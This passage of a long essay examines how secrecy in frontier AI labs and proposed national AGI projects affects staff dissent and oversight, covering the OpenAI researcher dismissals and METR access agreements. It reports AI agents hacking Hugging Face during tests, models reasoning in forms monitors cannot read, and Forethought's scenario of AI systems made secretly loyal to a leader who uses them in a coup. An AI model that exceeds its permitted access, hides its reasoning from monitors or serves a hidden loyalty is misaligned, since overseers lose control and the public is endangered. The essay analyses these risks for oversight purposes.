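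Nobody knows how many researchers would agree to such terms. Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force thinks engineers would refuse to move to a remote site. Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best would go, because they see the work as a calling and would hate to be left behind. Aschenbrenner expects social life there to be similar to San Francisco's, where the same small circle works and spends weekends together. None of them cites a survey. If participation were voluntary, the people most troubled by secrecy would be the most likely to stay away, so the project would begin with fewer people inclined to criticize it.

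### What the proposals say about disagreement

The introduction to the Commission's report makes a good argument for protecting dissent, although it is about China. The commissioners warn that Xi Jinping's demand for loyalty has left few ways to dissent, so probably nobody could dissuade him from a step that risked a catastrophic conflict. An American project could run the same kind of risk if its staff could not challenge its director, but the AGI recommendation gives them no way to do so. When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. He acknowledged the risks and said "we're gonna have to confront those issues".

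Aschenbrenner describes a decision that staff might dispute. In *Situational Awareness*, he imagines leaders who have ambiguous measurements of whether their AI is safe and are considering whether to delay the next training run by three months. They then receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He wants a serious chain of command to make that choice, though he admits he isn't confident a government project would be competent at it. He proposes no way for a researcher who thinks the decision is wrong to challenge it, which is surprising because he once took his own complaint about OpenAI's security to members of its board. He concedes that "scarcely any attention" has gone into how the project's checks and balances would work.

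Harris and Harris give disagreement far more thought, because their sources described companies that suppress it. Executives at some leading labs shut down their own researchers' calls for better security. According to one former researcher, labs try to crack down on technical staff they suspect of talking to the government. Dozens of people in companies and government complained that company policy teams filter what officials hear. A government project could improve on this if officials spoke to the researchers directly.

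Harris and Harris recommend this, along with whistleblower protections, a duty to report problems, and an ombudsman for AI control who answers to the project's leaders. They expect real warnings to be ambiguous and easy to dismiss in a race, so they want the ombudsman to have technical expertise and some authority over deployment.

These measures would help most when a company was hiding a danger from the government. They would help less when the government itself was in a hurry, because the people hearing the complaint would be the ones who had set the pace. Harris and Harris say that the project must be able to halt if control looks too difficult. But they also call for a substantial lead over China and active operations to slow its progress, and officials committed to both might find it very hard to order a halt.

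### Four degrees of government involvement

A government could take part in frontier AI without owning it. The table below shows four degrees of government involvement. The last column lists the controls that would probably come with each, since the proposals leave much of this open.

| Degree | What the government does | Which controls arrive, and for whom |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary help with security | Shares intelligence on threats and tests a company's defences | Clearances and classification for the few people who receive secret briefings; compartments only if the company wants them; polygraphs rarely |
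| Security conditions in contracts | Pays for AI work and requires the company to protect it | Clearances, classification and compartments for staff on secret contracts; polygraphs where the agency demands them |
| Public-private project | Supervises a joint effort, which companies run and help to finance | Clearances, classification and compartments for the whole core team; polygraphs probably for the most sensitive posts |
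| Full state control | Owns the project and employs its researchers | All four controls, with the state as employer too |

Several of the initial steps Harris and Harris propose belong to the first degree. The National Security Agency would help companies test their defences, and the government would brief them regularly on threats. It would also declassify useful warnings quickly, so a security chief could explain new rules to uncleared colleagues.

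The Commission's contracts could fit the second degree or the third, depending on how much of the industry they covered. Aschenbrenner expects the third. In *Situational Awareness* he imagines companies agreeing, more or less voluntarily, to combine their efforts in a joint venture, with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. He accepts that the military might employ the researchers directly, but does not think this is necessary.

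Harris and Harris also favour a partnership. They think that if one department oversaw it, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience of supercomputers, security and nuclear non-proliferation. Most of the energy and defence specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such a fast-moving project day to day. The government would instead supervise at a high level, and oversee security, control of the AI and the integrity of the chain of command.

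The largest change for staff comes between the second degree and the third. An employee who dislikes the terms of a secret contract can ask for other work or join a rival. If the leading companies had merged into a single project, there might be no frontier work outside it, and no independent researchers at the same level to compare results with. Moving from the third degree to the fourth would make less difference to secrecy. An engineer at Lockheed Martin who works on a secret aircraft needs a clearance just as an air force officer does, and neither may discuss the aircraft with a journalist.

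### Where the United States stood in December 2026

Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, so it is too early to say he was wrong, but there had been little progress toward one by May 2026. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by then the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided the trillions of dollars Aschenbrenner expected, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, which gives it emergency powers over industry, for such a project.

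Neither the June 2026 executive order on AI innovation and security nor the agreements to run AI on classified networks created a national AGI project. The agreements are closest to the second degree. Staff who maintain a model on a classified network would ordinarily need clearances and could not discuss what they saw there. But the agreements concern the government's use of AI, and they would not place colleagues who develop the next model elsewhere in the company under the same rules.

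The newest body is the "Super Intelligence Force", named with President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. On October 4, 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. The force is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

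The task force's immediate job is to report on the risks of AI and what responsibility the federal government should take for them, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. The report is due on February 1, 2027, 120 days after October 4. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the task force would leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The task force will also review how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents, and recommend improvements within existing legal powers.

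The task force has to write a report, and its mandate doesn't put it in charge of building AI or vetting company staff, but it does bring the intelligence agencies closer to the companies. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* notes, citing the Washington Post, that the agencies had already sought a larger part in evaluating advanced models. If officials began to share classified findings from such evaluations, the staff who received them would need clearances, even at a private company. The task force's charter allows the White House to extend its work beyond the 120 days or hand its functions to a permanent agency.

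## The case that secrecy would silence the people who see the danger

Some critics of secret AGI development still want model weights protected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, wants to keep the weights away from terrorists. Forethought, a research organization that studies how societies could handle very advanced AI, recommends strong security for them. Both object to secrecy about what the models can do, how safe they are and who is using them.

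The critics make three arguments. First, a small cleared group would miss mistakes that outsiders might catch. Second, leaders could more easily misuse AI if nobody was able to refuse or expose them. Third, staff cannot consent or object to uses of their work that they are forbidden to know about.

### Error: too few people to catch a mistake

Kokotajlo bases his case against secrecy on the risk of mistakes in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project. He guesses that companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep quiet for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition or an order to stop. They would also need fewer people than earlier secret projects did, since AI would do much of the research.

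A few dozen people inside the project would then have to work out whether the newest model was trustworthy. An equally small group of company leaders and government officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to dismiss and which solutions cost too much. Officials would hesitate to consult outside experts, who might leak. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system that does not have the goals its makers intended, run by people who believe it does. He worries most about flaws that a model would try to hide, because a very capable model might prevent anyone from noticing and fixing them.

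Kokotajlo also predicts that the project's leaders would tell the president early and ask for his help in keeping the technology from China, because a whistleblower's warning might alarm him into shutting the project down if he didn't already know about it. He would then be inclined to see a whistleblower as a traitor, and the White House could help suppress or discredit the warning. Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the government involved because it has a serious chain of command, but in Kokotajlo's account, bringing in the president could leave staff with nobody in power to appeal to.

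All of this is a forecast, and Kokotajlo says he is not confident in it. He gives rough odds for the ways a model's goals might go wrong, but they add up to 95 per cent and include two categories that he never defines. One of his historical examples counts partly against his argument. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued about them and concluded that the test was safe, so a secret group got the most important question right without outside help.

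Kokotajlo replies that an AGI project would have similar arguments, but with fewer calculations and more speculation. Engineers can calculate a rocket's path from the laws of physics, yet some rockets still blow up. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting which goals a neural network will acquire in training, and methods for checking afterwards are immature. This is a good reason to want more reviewers, because when calculation can't settle a question, the answer depends more on who discusses it.

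Kokotajlo would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models a company uses internally. The company would also publish a safety case, its reasons for believing it is not endangering the public, and let employees criticize the safety case on social media without prior approval. Kokotajlo thinks this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. He does not explain the estimate, and he accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions.

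Proponents of secrecy reply that rivals would learn whatever the reviewers learned. Kokotajlo used to share this worry. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public doesn't. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he reports that security experts at major AI companies assume China has probably already penetrated the companies and could take anything it really wanted.

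That report is hearsay. Aschenbrenner would take it as proof that companies need much better security, while Kokotajlo takes it as a sign that secrecy would mainly keep Americans ignorant. Kokotajlo's argument gets weaker as security improves, because a well-defended project might have secrets that China doesn't already know. It is also less convincing about rival American companies, which can't spy as well as a state can. But he is surely right that a safety case would help a competitor much less than the code would.

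### What OpenAI staff noticed before managers acted

The argument from error assumes that people close to the work notice problems early and that their leaders may not listen. Two sets of warnings at OpenAI support this.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Months earlier, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026). This account is third-hand, since Constantin takes it from a letter to OpenAI by 20 members of Congress, who took it from the New York Times. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter. They also protested against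 its dismissal of three safety researchers in October.

OpenAI has since built new monitors and replayed the incident with them. The company says the monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers have an advantage in a replay because they know what they are looking for, but the result still suggests that the two employees had identified a weakness OpenAI was able to fix.

Staff had also long complained about lax security. According to NDTV, three people familiar with the company said it had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and nobody consistently checked the changes for security problems.

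The security firm Hacktron AI says that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached the shared code repository that had worried staff. OpenAI says that it now reviews its internal tools regularly and that the repository does not contain its model weights.

Proponents of state-grade security should welcome these complaints, because the employees were objecting to their managers' priorities and wanted much of what RAND and Sella Nevo want. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If strict controls made employees afraid to complain, a company might hear less about weaknesses in its security.

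None of this shows how often worried employees are right. Reporters have little reason to write about a warning that came to nothing, so the known cases probably overstate it. An employee may misread a test result or lack information that managers have. Investigating a mistaken complaint about monitoring takes little effort, but halting a training run because of one could delay a project by weeks that its leaders think they can't spare. The OpenAI cases support a duty to investigate such warnings more than a right for staff to stop the work.

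Both sets of warnings also went to people inside the company. Classification would still have allowed an employee to tell an executive that the monitoring was poor, provided both had access to the information, but it could have prevented the later press reports, from which Congress learned what to ask about. After Reuters asked OpenAI about the security complaints, the company announced plans for its "next internal security sprint". The timing does not prove that the questions caused the announcement, but employees had been making the same complaints privately for years.

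### Abuse of power: leaders who no longer need their staff

Even a dictator needs soldiers who will fight and officials who will carry out orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could end this dependence. A leader might replace people with AI systems that obey only him. He might make AI systems secretly loyal to himself before the government or the army started using them. Or he might keep the most powerful capabilities, such as hacking and weapons design, for a small circle.

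Staff at AI companies matter most as a check on hidden loyalties in AI models. Forethought thinks it would be very difficult to insert one into a prominent model unnoticed today, because it would take a lot of technical work. But if AI systems did all the research, a chief executive could order the change without telling any employees, and those systems could then build the same loyalty into their successors.

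Forethought illustrates the danger with an invented national programme called Project Prometheus. Its director, Nathan Reeves, gradually replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he has every later system made secretly loyal to himself, and robots under his control eventually surround the White House. Although the story is not evidence that this will happen, it shows that staff would have to act well before any visible coup, while people still do enough of the work to notice.

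Secrecy would let such a leader use security as a reason to keep the best models to himself and conceal how capable they were. Forethought therefore wants a significant number of employees to know what the models can do and how the project is using them. Officials, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors should know too. Forethought treats whistleblower protection as a failsafe for when these arrangements break down.

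This is compatible with very strong security. Forethought considers senior executives the most serious insider threat, and it wants measures that would stop them as well as spies. Several people would review all the code used to develop a model, and separate teams would control different stages of the work. The project would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone checking could see whether someone had altered it. The two-person rules in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* have a similar effect. Such measures could make abuse harder, but only if the people in charge aren't exempt.

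Aschenbrenner would reply that a private chief executive is the greater danger, and that courts and elections restrain a government. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if a government merged the leading companies. Competing companies have the expertise to recognize each other's malpractice and a reason to expose it. After a merger, few people outside the project would understand its technology well enough to recognize malpractice. The government could write checks and balances into the project's rules, but leaders could drop them more easily than a company can escape its competitors.

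Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though its rough research note says the overall answer is very unclear. A merger would reduce racing between American companies and probably make the weights harder to steal. But a single project would also be a more tempting target, so Forethought is unsure whether the risk of theft would fall. This uncertainty weakens the assumption that a national project would clearly make AI more secure in return for the loss of outside scrutiny.

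Forethought also accepts part of the concern about leaks. It would not share military capabilities widely, and it would give powerful hacking tools first to those who protect critical systems. It would share capabilities that are too dangerous to publish with trusted outsiders, such as auditors, AI safety institutes and representatives of the executive and the legislature, and have several parties monitor their use. A classified project could meet those conditions if it gave the outsiders security clearances and they had the expertise to understand what they saw.

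The larger weakness is that staff may not remain a check for long. If AI systems can do everyone's job, a leader loses nothing when an engineer refuses. Forethought proposes keeping different teams of people in charge of separate stages of development even after full automation is possible. It also proposes configuring AI systems to alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. A leader who wanted to seize power would have a strong reason to remove both protections. Forethought accepts this, but hopes that other powerful people would resist and that many leaders would not try without an easy opportunity.

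### Consent: uses that staff are not allowed to know about

In spring 2026, Google was negotiating a deal that would let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. On April 27, more than 600 employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse. They included over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026).

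The employees were most worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but they asked Google to reject all classified work. Otherwise, they wrote, harmful uses might happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. Their request covered everything because they would have no way to tell which secret uses were wrong.

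Google signed the agreement within hours. It permits the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). The article also reports that the agreement bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, considers the restriction non-binding. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he writes that the published wording is that the AI "should not" serve these purposes.

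Staff can assess the ethics of a project when they know its purpose. A few months earlier, on February 11, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Turner cites a Bloomberg report that the decision followed an internal ethics review, though Google blamed a lack of resources. The reviewers could assess the project because the Pentagon had described it. Turner argues that a classified deal for any lawful purpose would give staff no such warning, since nobody in the government will tell Google that Gemini helped choose a target.

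Turner also raises a safety problem that is separate from the ethics of war. Some AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers read this record for signs of deception. Turner expects Gemini to run in a secure military data centre with no connection to Google, where the company's specialists could not see the record. Unless the military trained its own specialists, a model that deceived its users would be less likely to be caught. Turner is guessing about the technical arrangements, but the isolation he describes is normal for classified networks.

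Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this combination a double black box. Government secrecy is one box, and AI whose reasoning even its users can't follow is the other. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, a summary of her 2025 book of the same name, she argues that AI will make the executive branch harder to check on national security. She would still rely heavily on whistleblowers and on the bodies that already oversee classified work, including Congress, the courts and inspectors general. She tries to make oversight work within secrecy, which is a more moderate position than that of the Google employees, who wanted Google to stay out of classified work altogether.

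The Pentagon answers that lawful use already means following American law and military procedure. The democratic argument for this position is that voters choose the officials who command the armed forces but not the staff of a software supplier. An engineer who dislikes the government's decisions can find another job. This is a powerful objection to giving employees a veto over military policy, but a weaker one to their wish to be told roughly what they are working on, because an engineer can only resign over something she knows about or suspects.

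Sofia Liguori's case shows how the purpose of a job can change after someone accepts it. She joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on AI for routing power more efficiently through the electrical grid. In February 2025, Google removed a pledge not to build weapons or surveillance technology from its AI principles. Liguori stopped work for a time when she learned of the classified Pentagon contract, and resigned in October 2026, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She could make that decision without knowing any military secrets because she knew the contract existed, but a government could classify that too.

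### How much open protest has achieved

Defenders of secrecy can point out that open dissent often fails, so staff might lose little by giving it up. Much of the evidence comes from Turner, who emailed three of Google's top executives in February 2026 to object to its work for immigration agencies. None of them replied. Around 250 colleagues signed his petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any military deal that crossed basic ethical limits. Turner then used his holidays to write a 25-page plan for overseeing military contracts. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but Turner never received an evaluation.

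Senior managers had assured Turner that Google would not accept such a deal. He learned from a chat group that it had, and soon resigned. This is only his side of the story, and he warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations.

Google staff had more success in 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company abandoned the contract. The 2026 letter had far fewer signatures. Refusal had probably also become riskier, because the Pentagon had just cut off Anthropic for seeking limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

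Several people resigned over Google's military work without reversing it. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported a director's departure in June. In October the BBC spoke to several tech workers, some of whom had recently left DeepMind, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

But protest did affect the negotiations. In March 2026, Dean and other Google employees signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner quotes a New York Times report that the signatures made some officials more reluctant to rely on Google, because they remembered Project Maven and feared that the company might back out again. The officials eventually made the deal, so the effect was at most a delay. Yet it came from a protest eight years earlier that anyone could read about, and from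 employees who were free to sign a public document.

The failures at Google are therefore a poor argument for secrecy. Executives ignored hundreds of employees who could organize across the company, talk to lawyers and explain their resignations in public. A lone researcher with a classified concern could do none of this and would depend almost entirely on whether the official who heard the concern chose to act.

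## Whether security can cover weights without covering safety information

Daniel Kokotajlo and Forethought want companies to guard model weights closely but be open about how safe the models are. A company can do both if weights are all it has to protect. If it also has to protect ideas about how to build models, its secrecy rules will cover some of what a worried employee would most want to discuss.

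### Why weights and ideas need different protection

Model weights take up far more data than ideas do, so they take much longer to steal. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte of storage. The weights would total about one terabyte, and a thief who can send out one megabyte a second would need more than eleven and a half days to steal them. An idea for a better architecture might fit in a 500-character message, which would take less than a thousandth of a second to send over the same connection.

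If the company cut the connection to a hundredth of that speed, stealing the weights would take over three years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. Sending the message would still take only a twentieth of a second. A data cap like the one in the SL5 Standard can therefore stop a thief from sending out the weights but not the idea, because any connection that can carry an ordinary email can carry the idea too.

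A cap alone is not enough. A thief who found ten ways out at the original speed could take the model in little over a day, and one who copied it to a portable drive wouldn't need the network. So the company would also have to ban drives and search people at the exit. These measures still restrict machines and objects, whereas protecting an idea requires restricting speech, as RAND's stricter levels for insights do.

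A safety warning can be as short as a trade secret, so no filter could tell them apart by size. An employee could say in one text message, for example, that the newest model hides its reasoning from monitors. Someone would have to read the message and decide whether it was allowed.

Strict rules on speech don't have to suppress safety findings, though. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gives each unreleased model a code name, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the name even when both people in a conversation know which model it refers to, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). For each evaluation, METR also makes a private copy of its code that only the people working on that evaluation can open. It still publishes risk assessments under these restrictions.

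Much of the information a safety reviewer needs, such as the safety case that Kokotajlo wants companies to publish, would be of little use to a rival. Companies could protect their technical ideas and still let staff talk quite freely about a model that broke its instructions during a test.

### Model architecture is the hard case

This separation is hardest for architecture, the design that determines how information moves through a model. In late 2024, OpenAI released a model that wrote out its reasoning before it answered. This made it better at mathematics and coding, and other companies soon adopted the method. Researchers also check this written reasoning, known as the chain of thought, for signs of deception.

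A different architecture could remove that record by letting a model do more of its reasoning internally, as numbers that people can't read, instead of writing it down. Some researchers call this "neuralese". It might also make the model more capable, so a company would have good commercial reasons both to build it and to hide how it works. A rival would want to know about the design to copy it, and a safety researcher would want to know because it could make monitoring much less useful.

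This overlap already leads to disputes between companies and outside evaluators, and to redactions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a person familiar with their negotiations, who told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also matter for assessing a model's risks.

Keeping architecture secret may also help safety, because rivals who heard that a hard-to-monitor design worked might well try to copy it. On September 1, 2026, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", but he also worried about setting off an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor.

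The best way to prevent that race would be for companies to agree not to start it, but someone would have to check that they were keeping the agreement. A company that hides its architecture from every outsider can't easily prove that it has kept its promise. So secrecy might delay a race, but it would make a lasting agreement harder to reach.

One partial solution is to disclose what a design does without disclosing how it works. For example, an employee could warn that the next model will reason in a form nobody can read, but leave out the method. Companies could also publish test results that show how much a reader can learn from a model's written reasoning. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI says it has released its own tests of this kind for others to use.

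But such tests need a trained model, and an employee who objects to a design would want to say so before the company has spent heavily on it. Even from a warning without technical details, rivals would learn that the company thought the approach was worth pursuing. It could be reasonable both for the company to treat that as a secret and for a safety researcher to think that outsiders need to know.

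### The dismissals at OpenAI

Three OpenAI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, lost their jobs in a dispute over this kind of information. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors.

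In summer 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid more opaque models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorized him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

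Korbak was also working with outsiders. OpenAI had let METR investigate how its agents came to hack Hugging Face in July, and had assigned Korbak to help. METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to examine the records. Korbak says he talked with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

OpenAI staff already disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR might not get enough access. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) later published a letter citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had set the terms of the audit and provided data from only one week of the agents' operation.

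Within weeks of The Information's story about Astra, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Security officers called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the officers told him they suspected Greenblatt was the source and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages to Greenblatt. The officers found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The firings were public by October 1, when Common Dreams published *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026).

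### What each side says

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its October 9 statement, it described "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything the researchers had mentioned publicly. The company denies that it fired them for raising safety concerns and says it has never fired anyone for that. It also says it forgives mistakes made in good faith. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

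All three deny sharing confidential OpenAI information with anyone outside the company. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. Korbak says he was told he was fired for dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels. But he wrote on X that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

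Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, accusing her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. METR, which has since hired him, and Redwood both say that they take confidentiality seriously.

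Outsiders can't tell who is right. In OpenAI's favour, it had tolerated a good deal of public criticism from these employees when it could have punished them for it. thezvi quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what the company did and was glad he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written, while still working there, that there was a more than ten per cent chance that AI would kill everyone.

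But the researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI might have good reasons not to publish one, since it could reveal the secret or damage someone's privacy. Neither reason explains why the company couldn't tell the three researchers privately, because they would already know what they had shared. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says the company told him exactly which action he was fired for.

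Korbak calls the disappearing messages a basic security practice, and they do protect a conversation if someone later steals the phone. They also hurt both sides by removing evidence that could have shown whether the researchers leaked anything. A company could avoid this problem by requiring staff to use a recorded channel for all outside contacts, but managers might then be able to read every conversation in which an employee criticized them.

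Permission to talk to an outsider did not settle what the researchers could say or which app they could use. They say OpenAI had approved their dealings with Greenblatt or METR and that they kept within their mandate. If OpenAI is right, they used legitimate contacts to share something they shouldn't have. Either way, a company that wants staff to work with independent experts needs to tell them beforehand what they can share and how.

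### The open letter and the questions from Congress

The researchers made this request in an open letter the following week. They addressed the letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, so that nobody has to guess what is allowed. They also urged it to keep its promise to bring in independent assessors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts.

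Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers denied being The Information's source. They wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. They also worried that OpenAI's public comments about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. Persuading employees that it is safe to follow the letter's advice is harder. Korbak later told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI staff, so his remark is weak evidence of how widespread the fear is. His claim is still plausible, because the company has not said publicly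 which conduct was unacceptable.

The letter from 20 House Democrats followed on October 29, with 11 sets of questions to be answered by November 13. Constantin reports that Representative Greg Casar and his colleagues asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or speaking to safety groups, and they asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

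OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly by early December. The lawmakers had no power to compel an answer when they wrote, but Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will gain the power to issue subpoenas when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A committee could then demand the investigation file even if OpenAI considered it confidential.

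### Secrecy without classification

OpenAI needed no clearance system or classified information to investigate private conversations and end three careers at the company. Its confidentiality policies, security team and power to dismiss people were enough to make contact with an outside expert dangerous for an employee, whatever the researchers had actually done.

Nobody has accused the three of taking model weights. The leak that prompted the investigation was about a technique, so even perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented the dispute. This makes it less likely that a security plan limited to weights would leave staff free to talk. Companies have commercial reasons to guard their ideas even without a government request, and would probably keep investigating such leaks.

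The researchers could still protest despite company secrecy. They published their letter, gave their side to reporters and described what the company had told them. Members of Congress could then ask specific questions.

OpenAI was a private employer protecting its commercial secrets when it dismissed the researchers, so the case can't show how government officials in a national AGI project would handle a similar complaint. Officials might be harsher, because they could treat a disclosure as a crime, or fairer, if the researchers had a hearing before someone who didn't stand to profit from the model. One disputed case also can't establish how often security investigations catch people who have done nothing wrong.

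### What Anthropic will and won't let METR see

Two weeks after the dismissals became public, Anthropic announced a more explicit arrangement with METR, under which it had started giving six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model does not act as its developers intend.

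There are three exceptions: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic considers details of its architectures especially likely to leak. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see the private evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

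Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This warns readers that they aren't seeing everything, though they would have to trust METR's judgement of how much the redacted material matters.

For staff, the main advantage of a published list of exceptions is that they know the rule beforehand. An Anthropic employee who tells METR about a worrying test result is doing what the company has said employees may do. The three OpenAI researchers say they acted within the norms of the time, but they also wrote about "shifting lines", and a norm that may have changed is much harder to follow than a published list.

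The exception for architecture is still serious. METR can examine a model's behaviour and the company's safeguards, so it may notice that the model's written reasoning has become less informative, but it will find it harder to learn why or to tell whether a planned model will be worse. Anthropic could let one or two evaluators examine the relevant part of a design under stricter conditions. METR's use of code names and private copies of code suggests that it could keep such a secret, although each additional person who knows it makes a leak more likely.

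An evaluator that depends on a company for access still faces pressure even if it has a formal right to publish. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it challenged relatively few redactions during an earlier pilot. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what companies should disclose to assessors and the public.

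On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. They are allowed to see source code when an evaluation requires it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Source code can reveal how a model is built, so some of these assessors might learn more about OpenAI's designs than METR can about Anthropic's.

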